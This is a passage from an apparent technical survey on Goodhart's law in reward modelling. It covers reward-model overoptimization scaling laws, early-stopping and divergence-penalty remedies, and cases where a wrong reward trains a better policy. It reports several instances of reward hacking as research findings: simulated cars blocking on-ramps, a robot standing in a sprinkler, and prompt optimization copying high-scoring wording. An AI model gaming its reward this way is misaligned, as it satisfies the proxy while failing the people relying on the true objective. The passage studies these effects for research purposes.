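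A policy can raise its average proxy reward with little divergence by behaving as usual almost all the time and very rarely producing something with an enormous error. Raising the probability of a rare event from *q* to *p* adds about *p* · log(*p*/*q*) to the divergence. Suppose that errors exceed *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A policy that makes errors above 1,000 happen 1% of the time adds at least 10 to the average reward, at a divergence of about 0.15. A policy that makes errors above a million happen once in 100,000 times also adds at least 10, at a divergence of only 0.0003. This doesn't work when errors are normally distributed, because making an error of 1,000 standard deviations happen 1% of the time requires a divergence of about 5,000.

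If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty instead raises the expected true value without bound.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case better matches real reward models. They scored 16,000 pieces of text from Llama 7B-chat with the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, at a divergence of 13.35. So the reward models they examined didn't seem vulnerable to this failure, although light-tailed rewards only suggest light-tailed errors, and a stronger search might find worse cases. The proof also shows only that the bad policies exist, and training may never find them. The failure is called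 "catastrophic Goodhart", but it means that the policy ends up no better than the reference policy, which wastes the training but isn't necessarily a disaster.

### When the error depends on the true value

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the true value, which is hard to believe. People choose a proxy because it is accurate in ordinary situations, and it tends to go wrong in unusual ones. An expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but give top marks to one written to manipulate the expert. That error is large because the proposal is bad, so it is not independent of the proposal's true value.

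Kwa and colleagues accept that independence between true value and error seems to fail in practice, and that the obvious ways of weakening the assumption make the favorable result false. Suppose that true values are normal with a variance of 1 and errors are normal with a variance of 4. If they are independent, the expected true value rises by 0.2 per point of score, without limit. If we then remove the error from every outcome whose true value is outside the range from −1 to 1, the proxy becomes more accurate, but the expected true value can no longer rise above 1. An outcome worth 10 still scores 10 but is extremely rare, while an outcome worth 1 can reach the same score with an error of 4.5 standard deviations. The unlimited rise depended on errors raising the scores of the best outcomes as much as those of mediocre ones.

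Selection can also cause unlimited harm when the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has the same average and variance at every true value but a heavier tail for worse outcomes. Selecting the highest scores then lowers the expected true value without limit, and checking averages and variances would not reveal the danger.

They also simulated a recommender whose designer underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the designer's measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. But the setting that scored highest on the designer's measure produced an actual satisfaction of only 986, while the best setting produced 56,539.

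Majka and El-Mhamdi set out to drop the independence assumption. Their normal model allows any covariance. In their second model, the true value *G* is exponential, the error is heavy-tailed, and low values of *G* tend to come with large errors. As the threshold *m* rises, the expected true value falls to zero, its minimum, so this is a strong Goodhart effect. It falls roughly as (η/*m*)^(*b*−1), where η is the smallest possible error and *b* now measures how quickly the error's tail thins out. At a threshold of ten times η, the expected true value is about 0.01 when *b* = 3 and about 0.001 when *b* = 4. Unlike with independent errors, thinner tails make the outcome worse, because a given large error is then stronger evidence that the true value is low.

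The two models show that the thickness of the tail is not enough to predict the result, but we can't tell from them which kind of dependence real proxies have. Measurements therefore matter more than general theory here.

### The measured rise and fall of true reward

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its scores served as the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which reply in each pair it scored higher. They then optimized for the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold reward.

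The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, the gain in gold reward closely followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how much the proxy helps at first and β how quickly its errors outweigh that help. By these formulas, best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and loses its entire gain at twice that distance, while reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Over a wide range past the peak, therefore, more optimization makes the result worse, but it still beats the initial policy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

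Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but peaked at about the same distance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier and didn't raise the gold reward reached at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their training settings.

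Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they would have produced a steady rise. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. Their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want, which would add more error.

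Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how reward models that reason before giving a score beat simpler ones on validation tests, but often did worse than them once a policy was trained against them. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before it stops improving.

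In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the true reward directly, by whether answers were correct, rather than with a stand-in. They applied best-of-*n* to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with up to 512 answers per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

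Their remedy subtracts a penalty for unusual answers. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and its prediction error on a new answer measures how unusual that answer is. With the penalty, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 samples. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the least unusual answer gave 80.3% at 512 samples. On the harder tasks, this method scored 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for combining the penalty with the reward. So most of the damage came from unusual answers, and on some tasks the reward model added nothing useful.

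How much pressure a proxy can take also depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

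√min(log *D*, *K*),

where *D* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the optimizer may use. Extra divergence helps until *K* reaches about log *D*. Beyond that, the data can't tell the remaining candidates apart, and further optimization mostly selects for error. According to their bounds, ten times as much data supports between about three and ten times as many best-of-*n* samples.

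Progress is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *D* by only 40%. In the experiments, the peak gold reward for the smallest proxy fitted this curve with an *R*² of 0.992. A plain logarithm did almost as well at 0.990, so the data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong. The policy had only 4 billion parameters, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted its replies instead of training it, so the results may not carry over to training a frontier model.

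Pushing a proxy harder doesn't always end up lowering the true reward. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways the average true reward can change as *n* grows in best-of-*n*: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. This curve has at most one turning point if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. They claim the same for any true reward, but the options from the earlier example provide a counterexample. Suppose the reference policy produces B half the time, C 40% of the time, A 9.9% of the time and D 0.1% of the time. When proxy P makes the choice, the average true value is 4.4 with one draw, falls to 3.9 with two, rises to 9.3 with forty and falls to 0.5 with a thousand.

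The proxy can also rise while the true value stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case in which an automatic search for better prompts raised a model's score for explanation quality from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt made the model copy the wording that earned a high score, but the model was no more precise at finding defects.

### Stopping before the fall

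If the true reward rises and then falls, the obvious remedy is to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm for finding it, but they need a sample of true rewards, for instance from a better and more expensive judge. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs only a limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

They measure this by the angle between two rewards, treating each as a direction in the space of visit counts, as in the proof about unhackable proxies. After removing the parts of each reward that can't affect the ranking of policies, the angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. If it is less than 90 degrees, a small step in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Once training reaches the edge of the possible visit counts and has to continue along that edge,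 raising the proxy may no longer raise the true reward.

A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Let *x* and *y* describe how far behavior has moved from the starting policy, with *y* at most 1 and *x* at most 3. The proxy is *x* + 2*y* and the true reward is −*x* + 2*y*, so their directions are about 53 degrees apart. Training first moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches the boundary at (0.5, 1), where the true reward is 1.5. It then moves along that boundary to (3, 1). The proxy doubles from 2.5 to 5, but the true reward falls to −1, below its starting value of 0. If *x* couldn't exceed 1, training would end at (1, 1) with a true reward of 1, which is still better than the starting policy.

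Training stops as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's direction vector, where θ is the largest angle the designer considers possible. In the example, this threshold is 0.8 × √5 ≈ 1.79. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit of movement, so training continues. Sliding along the edge gains only 1, so training stops at (0.5, 1), exactly at the peak.

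If the true reward is 3*x* + *y* instead, stopping means missing an improvement. This reward is closer to the proxy, at 45 degrees, and would have risen from 2.5 to 10 along the edge. The rule still stops at the same place because it is designed to avoid lowering any true reward within the permitted angle.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on many small simulated environments, with proxies that blended the true reward with another random one. Without early stopping, the true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, and it includes falls that still ended above the starting point. With early stopping, the true reward never fell from its peak, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. If a proxy probably won't cause a fall, stopping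 early can therefore lose more reward than it saves. Early stopping makes most sense when a fall would be very harmful. The rule also fails if the designer underestimates the angle.

### Staying close to the reference policy

Another approach is to let training continue but penalize behavior that was rare under the reference policy, where the proxy earned its trust. Laidlaw and colleagues derived a guarantee for this approach. If the proxy's correlation with the true reward under that policy is *r*, then

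true gain ≥ (1/*r*) · [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) · χ²)],

where both gains are relative to the reference policy and in units of each reward's standard deviation under it. The χ² term is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which are their visit counts scaled to add up to 1.

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the divergence is 4 and the proxy gain is 1.2, the guaranteed rise is zero. A designer with an estimate of the correlation *r* can compute this lower bound without knowing the true reward. But there may be no policy that makes it positive, so the bound protects against hacking without guaranteeing improvement.

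Chi-squared divergence works here because it penalizes rare behavior much more heavily than KL divergence does. Chi-squared grows with the factor by which an action has become more likely, whereas KL grows with the logarithm of that factor. In the earlier example with power-law errors, the policy that produced errors above a million once in 100,000 times had a KL divergence of 0.0003 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

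Occupancy measures matter because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Comparing occupancy measures shows this difference. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, comparing occupancy measures is equivalent to comparing actions.

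Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalties in five environments. The table gives the true reward that the resulting policies earned, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL on actions | Proxy, χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
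| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on any of the proxies led to reward hacking. In the traffic simulation, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. With the chi-squared penalty, policies trained on the same proxies beat the reference policy in every environment. In traffic and glucose control, they achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, where the proxy leaves out the political damage some decisions cause, they achieved only about 11%.

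These figures are favorable because each is the median of five runs at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to estimate the right strength from the correlation. The chatbot has no direct-optimization result because its "true" reward was itself a reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues found could also be hacked with enough training.

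In the tomato-watering task, a robot earns true reward for watered plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. Training on this proxy with the chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 9.17, compared with 8.54 from training on the true reward itself. The gap is several times the variation between runs. But only the proxy run had the reference policy to guide it, so its advantage may have come from the penalty rather than the proxy.

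## When a wrong reward trains a better policy than the right one

In the tomato-watering task, the penalty may have been what helped. In other cases, it is the error in the reward itself.

A wrong reward can train a better policy than the right one only when training on the right one falls short of the best policy. The run may have ended too soon, in which case training on the wrong reward gets to the same policy faster. It's also possible that the learner would never reach the best policy, however long it trained, and that training on the wrong reward produces a better final policy. These cases are easy to confuse because a temporary plateau looks much like convergence.

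### How a mediocre reply traps a learner

A language model gives each possible reply a number called a logit, and the reply's probability is proportional to *e* raised to that number. In the simplest case, training on one reply has no direct effect on the logits of the others. Policy gradient then changes the logit of reply *y* at the rate

π(*y*) · (*r*(*y*) − *r̄*),

where π(*y*) is the reply's current probability and *r̄* is the average reward over everything the model might write. The difference in parentheses is the reply's advantage. The probability matters because the model learns only from replies it writes. A common reply that is a little better than average can therefore gain faster than a rare one that is much better.

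Suppose a model can give three kinds of reply to a prompt. It starts out writing the best kind 1% of the time, a mediocre kind 30% of the time and a bad kind 69% of the time. Suppose also that someone wrongly gives the mediocre kind the same score as the bad kind.

| Reply | Starting probability | True reward | Logit growth under the true reward | Wrong reward | Logit growth under the wrong reward |
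| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0144 | 1 | 0.0198 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.372 | −1 | −0.006 |
| Bad | 0.69 | −1 | −0.386 | −1 | −0.014 |

The average true reward is −0.44, so the best reply has an advantage of 1.44 and the mediocre one an advantage of 1.24. But the mediocre reply's logit grows about 26 times as fast as the best reply's, because the model writes the mediocre reply 30 times as often. Under the wrong reward, the average reward is −0.98, and only the best reply's logit grows.

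Logits are not the whole story, because a reply's probability also depends on how the others are doing. At first, the best reply actually gains probability faster under the true reward, since the bad replies are losing so much. But once the mediocre reply becomes more common than the bad ones, the best reply starts to shrink. Following the equations forward, with each kind treated as a single reply, gives the average true reward at later times:

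| Training time | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the wrong reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| 10 | 0.73 | −0.40 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the true reward, the model comes to write the mediocre reply more than 99.9% of the time, and the probability of the best reply falls from 1% to about 0.04%. Training then almost stops. The mediocre reply has hardly any advantage left because its reward is now close to the average, and the best reply has an advantage of 0.2 but almost never appears. The best reply becomes the most likely one at about time 14,000, compared with about 35 under the wrong reward.

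Both runs reach the same result, so the wrong reward's only benefit is speed, and that benefit depends on when training stops. The true reward produces the better policy until about time 37, and a developer who stopped at time 10 would have found the wrong reward nearly useless.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang and colleagues use the logit equation to sort reward errors by their effect on the true reward during training. The example contains a kind of error they call beneficial, a low score for a mediocre output that starts out more likely than the best one.

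The most familiar harmful error gives a bad output a higher score than the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. A less obvious error gives a bad output a middling score. The best output still ranks first, so maximizing the proxy would eventually produce it, but the model can get stuck on the bad output along the way. The model gets stuck the same way in the example, except that here the output it gets stuck on is worthless.

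Some reward errors make almost no difference. If an output's wrong score is still below the model's starting average, the output will usually lose probability anyway, so it hardly matters how far below average the score is, unless that output is the best one. Errors also matter little for outputs that the model almost never produces. Shang and colleagues proved that this holds even if training uses exact gradients, which take every possible output into account. But their guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on. For outputs with features of length 1, each extra unit of training time lowers the highest starting probability the guarantee covers by a factor of about 22,000. A rare output with a far too high score may therefore be harmless in a short run but become dangerous if training continues.

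For beneficial errors, they proved that using the true reward can cause an arbitrarily long delay. Suppose the best output starts with probability *p*, and the target is a reward between the mediocre output's and the best output's. Under the true reward, the time to reach the target grows at least as fast as *p*^(−14/13) as *p* shrinks. If the mediocre output instead gets the lowest score, the time grows no faster than 1/*p*.

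The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- There is one prompt with a finite list of outputs, and training takes infinitely small steps along the exact gradient.
- Each output has its own features, so training on one doesn't directly change another's logit.
- The mediocre output has a positive reward, and all the bad outputs share the same reward, which is zero or lower.
- The bad outputs start with a combined probability between 0.05 and 0.1 times the mediocre reward, and the best output starts out very rare.

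With true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the last condition requires the bad outputs to start with a probability between 4% and 8% and the best output to start below about one in a million, which leaves the mediocre output with more than 90%. The worked example is far outside these limits because its bad replies start at 69%. The simulations that Shang and colleagues ran with the same rewards are also far outside them, since the mediocre output started at 50% and the best one at 5%, 10% or 15%. The simulated models still stalled on the mediocre output, and for longer when the best output was rarer. They also stalled when training used sampled outputs instead of exact gradients.

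The assumption about separate features matters most for language models, because what a model learns from one reply usually carries over to others. If learning the mediocre output means unlearning the best one, and vice versa, the trap gets worse. For some starting points, training on the true reward then never gets above the mediocre reward, however long it runs, even though the model could in principle produce the best output almost every time. A wrong reward that scores the mediocre output as bad leads to a better policy, because only the best output's logit then rises.

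If the two outputs are similar, learning the mediocre one helps the model produce the best one. Under one set of conditions on the features, training on the true reward then doesn't leave the model stuck on the mediocre output. If the outputs are similar enough, giving the mediocre one a low score permanently keeps the model from the best one. A half-finished proof might be a step toward a full proof or a habit the model has to break, and scoring it too low would hurt training in the first case and help in the second.

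### Partial credit

When a task has several requirements, a designer can reward the model for each one it meets or only for meeting them all. Shang and colleagues compared these methods by adding a pair of instructions to each of 4,000 prompts and training the language model Qwen3-1.7B to follow them. In one pair, the response had to begin with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Under partial credit, the model earned 0.5 for each instruction it followed. Under all-or-nothing scoring, it earned 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

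When the model already followed one instruction noticeably more often than the other, partial credit sometimes taught it only the easier one, while all-or-nothing scoring could teach it both. When it followed both about equally often, either method tended to work. Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, showed the same pattern.

But in the setting where all-or-nothing scoring beat partial credit, it succeeded in only about half of the runs. In the rest, the model learned neither instruction. The worked example shows why this can happen. If the model writes eight replies at a time, 92% of batches contain none of the best replies. Under the wrong reward, every reply in such a batch scores −1, which is also the batch average, so the model learns nothing from it, whereas the true reward still teaches the model to prefer mediocre replies to bad ones. Qwen3-1.7B wrote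 96 replies per prompt, which makes it more likely that at least one follows both instructions, but doesn't help if the model almost never does so.

With some other pairs of instructions, the model learned both under partial credit even though one was much easier at the start. All-or-nothing scoring failed for one of these pairs. Shang and colleagues also cite work by Sun and colleagues on models that almost never produce a fully correct answer. Those models did better when training started with partial credit and later switched to all-or-nothing scoring than when it used all-or-nothing scoring throughout.

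Which of the two rewards is wrong depends on what the user wants. Shang and colleagues assume that only full compliance is useful, which makes all-or-nothing scoring the true objective and partial credit a well-meant error that can do harm. The experiment supports their account of the trap, but under this assumption it doesn't show a wrong reward beating the right one. If a response that follows one instruction is worth half as much to the user as one that follows both, partial credit is the true objective, and all-or-nothing scoring sometimes trains a better policy because it undervalues mediocre responses. Even then, an even chance of learning both instructions or neither is worth about the same on average as reliably learning one. A developer who can train several times and keep the best result would still prefer the even chance.

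### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Policy gradient depends on differences in reward, so a reward model that ranks replies perfectly but scores all the likely ones between 0.500 and 0.501 gives a very weak training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures these differences with reward variance, the variance of the scores over the replies the policy is likely to write. It proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the proxy, regardless of how accurate the reward model is.

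A second theorem compares two extreme reward models. One ranks every pair of replies correctly, but its rewards have so little variance that training can take arbitrarily long. The other puts one good reply far above the rest and ranks all other pairs in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible replies, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, but the policy quickly learns to give the good reply. That reply only has to be good enough to provide the desired gain, so a policy trained with the second reward model may reach a modest goal sooner and never improve beyond it.

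Razin and colleagues tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. The gold reward came from ArmoRM, an existing reward model. Five of the reward models were trained on ArmoRM's preferences over different mixtures of data. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking exactly but reduced the differences between its scores.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Pairs of the policy's own replies ranked correctly |
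| --- | --- | --- |
| Five learned reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| ArmoRM's ranking, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% |

Training with the squeezed version raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate reward models did. Across the six reward models, the improvement after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. Combining variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. Because there were only six models, and the researchers built one of them to make this point, these figures illustrate the theorem more than they measure how often the problem arises.

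In the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward, ArmoRM's score, more than training on ArmoRM directly with the same optimizer and starting point. The lead was temporary. With longer training on a learned reward model, the gold reward leveled off sooner than with direct training and sometimes fell. The more accurate rewards also typically moved the policy less far from its starting point for the same gain.

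Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the variance but also amplify the noise in the estimated gradient. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this rescaling didn't change the pattern.

In the worked example, the true reward starts with a variance of about 0.70 and the wrong reward with 0.04, so low initial variance can't explain why training on the true reward stalls. The true reward's variance collapses later, once nearly every reply is the mediocre one. A developer who checked variance only before training and picked the reward with more of it would have chosen the true reward, the one that stalls.

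The advantage of the less accurate reward model disappears in best-of-*n* selection. Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model with a perfect ranking always picks the best of the *n* replies, and Razin and colleagues note that no other reward model can do better on average. The squeezed version of ArmoRM trained the policy poorly, but it would be ideal for choosing among finished replies. When an error helps training, it does so by changing which replies the model later writes, and best-of-*n* doesn't change the model.

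If some reward errors help training, others have no effect, and even a perfect ranking can lead to slow learning, then accuracy should poorly predict which reward model trains best. Shang and colleagues tested this with 13 public reward models and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each language model with each reward model three times, again using ArmoRM as the gold reward. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

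The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked 83% of the pairs correctly, compared with 78% for RM-Gemma-2B. But when each was used to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the gold reward fell by 1.9 with internlm2-1_8b-reward and rose by 0.4 with RM-Gemma-2B. Of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward gave the largest improvement for OLMo-2-1B-SFT and the worst result for each of the other three language models. These results fit another theorem, in which Razin and colleagues prove that which of two reward models trains a better policy can depend on the starting policy.

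Shang and colleagues also tried a more forgiving measure of accuracy, which ignores a wrong ranking if the worse reply still scores below the average of the language model's own replies, since training would probably push that reply down anyway. This measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard test set with different prompts, was a considerably worse predictor. The experiment shows that counting errors misses much of what determines improvement, but it doesn't show that any particular error helped, because the 13 reward models differed in many ways.

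### Choosing a reward for a limited learner

Reinforcement learning researchers had asked long before these studies whether a learner might need a different reward from its designer's. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, studied what they called the optimal reward problem. The designer looks for the training reward *r* that maximizes

*J*_true(Alg(*r*)),

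where Alg(*r*) is the policy that a given learner ends up with when it trains on *r*. For a learner without limits, the true reward is always a solution. For a limited one, it may not be.

In one simulation, an agent lived in a small grid with two boxes, and its true reward counted only the food it ate. In one condition, the boxes held no food for the first half of the agent's life. A search over many possible rewards found that the best ones also rewarded the agent for opening boxes. An agent with such a reward had already learned to open them when the food arrived, while an agent rewarded only for food had no reason to learn this earlier. The reward for opening boxes misdescribed the goal, since opening an empty box has no value in itself, but it helped the agent learn to achieve that goal.

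*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into an algorithm. The designer supplies a true reward and possibly misleading hints. An inner loop trains the policy on a blend of the two, and an outer loop adjusts the blend to raise the resulting policy's true reward. If the hints do harm, the outer loop can reduce their weight to zero. Potential-based shaping can't replace this method, because it leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged and can make the update noisier.

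The blend can also compensate for defects in the learning algorithm. The most common form of policy gradient leaves out a discount factor, so its updates don't follow the gradient of any objective and can lead to a worse policy. Gupta and colleagues proved that, with a suitable training reward and discount factor, this biased method makes exactly the updates that the unbiased method would make on the true reward. The error in the training reward cancels the algorithm's error. But the outer loop has to measure the true reward to find this training reward, so the method doesn't help a designer who adopted a proxy because the true objective was impossible to measure.

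Novelty search goes further and leaves the goal out of the training reward. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to steer simulated robots through mazes. The usual approach favors robots that finish close to the exit. In a deceptive maze, this leads them into dead ends that are near the exit in a straight line but far from it by any open path. Lehman and Stanley instead favored robots that finished far from where earlier robots had finished. In 39 of 40 runs on their harder maze, this reward for novelty produced a robot that reached the exit, while the reward for closeness did so in only 3 of 40.

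Closeness to the exit was itself a proxy, since the researchers wanted a robot that reached it. The experiment therefore compared two proxies, and the one that looked less like the goal did better. Most of the runs that rewarded closeness never solved the maze within their budget, so the benefit of rewarding novelty was more than speed. That benefit depended on the maze being closed, because a robot that keeps finding new places to go inside a closed maze will sooner or later find the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could earn reward by wandering off in endless new directions, and the method lost most of its advantage.

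A planner can also do better with the wrong time horizon. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied planners that estimate from data how their environment works and then choose the best policy for that estimate. Their simulated environments had 10 states and 2 actions, and the true objective used a discount factor of 0.99, which means looking about 100 steps ahead. When data were scarce, planning with a smaller discount factor, and so a shorter horizon, produced policies that did better on the true objective.

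With a longer horizon, errors in the estimated environment add up over more steps, and the planner can be misled into choosing from more policies. With a discount factor of zero and a known reward, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so it can choose only one policy. As the horizon grows, different estimates of the environment can lead it to different policies, up to the 1,024 that exist with 10 states and 2 actions, and some of them look good only because of errors in the estimate. Jiang and colleagues' bound on the planner's loss has one part that grows as the planning horizon falls further short of the true one, and another that grows with the planning horizon but shrinks with more data. With a fixed amount of data, the shorter horizon therefore leads to a better policy, even if the planner has more computing time. This advantage goes away with more data, because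 the best planning horizon moves toward the true one as the estimate improves.

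## When the true measure is too noisy or too coarse to steer by

A shorter planning horizon helped when the planner had too little data to use the longer one. Developers of search engines, recommender systems and online platforms can face a similar problem. They may be able to calculate the true measure, but it leaves out most of what the system does, or chance changes it more than any single improvement does. Optimizing a different measure can then raise the true one more than optimizing it directly would.

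### Scoring a ranked list

A search engine or recommender gives each available item a score and shows the items in order of score. To judge the result, researchers need to know which items are relevant, for instance because the user later rated them highly. If *m* items are relevant and *r*₁ < *r*₂ < … < *r*ₘ are their positions in the list, three common metrics are:

- Reciprocal rank: 1/*r*₁. It depends only on the first relevant item, which suits a user who wants one good result and then stops.
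- Average precision: (1/*m*) Σ *k*/*r*ₖ. Here *k*/*r*ₖ is the share of relevant items among everything shown up to the *k*th relevant one.
- Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG): Σ 1/log₂(*r*ₖ + 1), divided by the highest value this sum could take. If relevance comes in grades, an item of grade *y* counts 2^*y* − 1 times.

The table scores three lists, each with two relevant items.

| Positions of the relevant items | Reciprocal rank | Average precision | nDCG |
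| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 10 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 2 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

Moving the lower item from position 10 to position 4 leaves reciprocal rank at 1/3 but raises average precision from 0.27 to 0.42. The move doesn't help a user who stops at the first relevant item, so reciprocal rank scores the list correctly. But a system in training also has to learn what relevant items look like. A feature that would have moved this item up, such as its topic or brand, might put a relevant item at the top of another user's list. The system can learn to use that feature from this example if it is trained on average precision, but not if it is trained on reciprocal rank.

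The training method LambdaRank shows how the information gets lost. It pushes apart the scores of each pair of relevant and irrelevant items, with a force proportional to how much the metric would change if the two swapped places. When the relevant items are at positions 3 and 10, eight irrelevant items rank above the lower one. Swapping the lower relevant item with any of these eight changes average precision, but swapping it with any of the six at positions 4 to 9 doesn't change reciprocal rank, so a system trained on reciprocal rank learns nothing from those six pairs.

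Average precision is still a flawed proxy for reciprocal rank. It scores a list with relevant items at ranks 3 and 4 above one with relevant items at ranks 2 and 10. nDCG does too, by a small margin, but reciprocal rank scores the second list higher. Both proxies are therefore hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. If training on them works better than training on reciprocal rank, it is because the system learns enough more from each list to outweigh the disagreement.

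### Training on one metric to do well on another

Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021), in *New Insights into Metric Optimization for Ranking-based Recommendation*, tested this on data from CiteULike, Epinions and two Amazon product categories, each with about 2,500 to 20,500 users. They trained the same simple recommender on different metrics and judged every version by every metric. Training on reciprocal rank gave significantly worse results than training on the other metrics, even when the models were judged by reciprocal rank. This happened with both LambdaRank and a method that optimizes a smoothed version of the metric over the whole list. For each model, they used the training round that scored best on the metric it was being judged by, so a model that peaked early was not at a disadvantage.

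A similar result held within a single family of metrics. Rank-biased precision assumes that a user moves from each item to the next with probability *p*. An impatient user with *p* = 0.8 looks at 5 items on average, and a patient user with *p* = 0.95 looks at 20. With LambdaRank, training for the patient user gave the best results on all six metrics, including the one for the impatient user. An item in tenth place counts 63% as much as one in first place for the patient user but only 13% as much for the impatient one, so training for the patient user makes more use of items far down the list.

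Li and colleagues kept only users with at least 25 relevant items and put at least 20 of each user's items in the training data. Reciprocal rank depends on just one of these at a time, so it discards an unusually large amount of information here. If each user had only one relevant item, average precision would equal reciprocal rank, and optimizing it instead would bring no gain.

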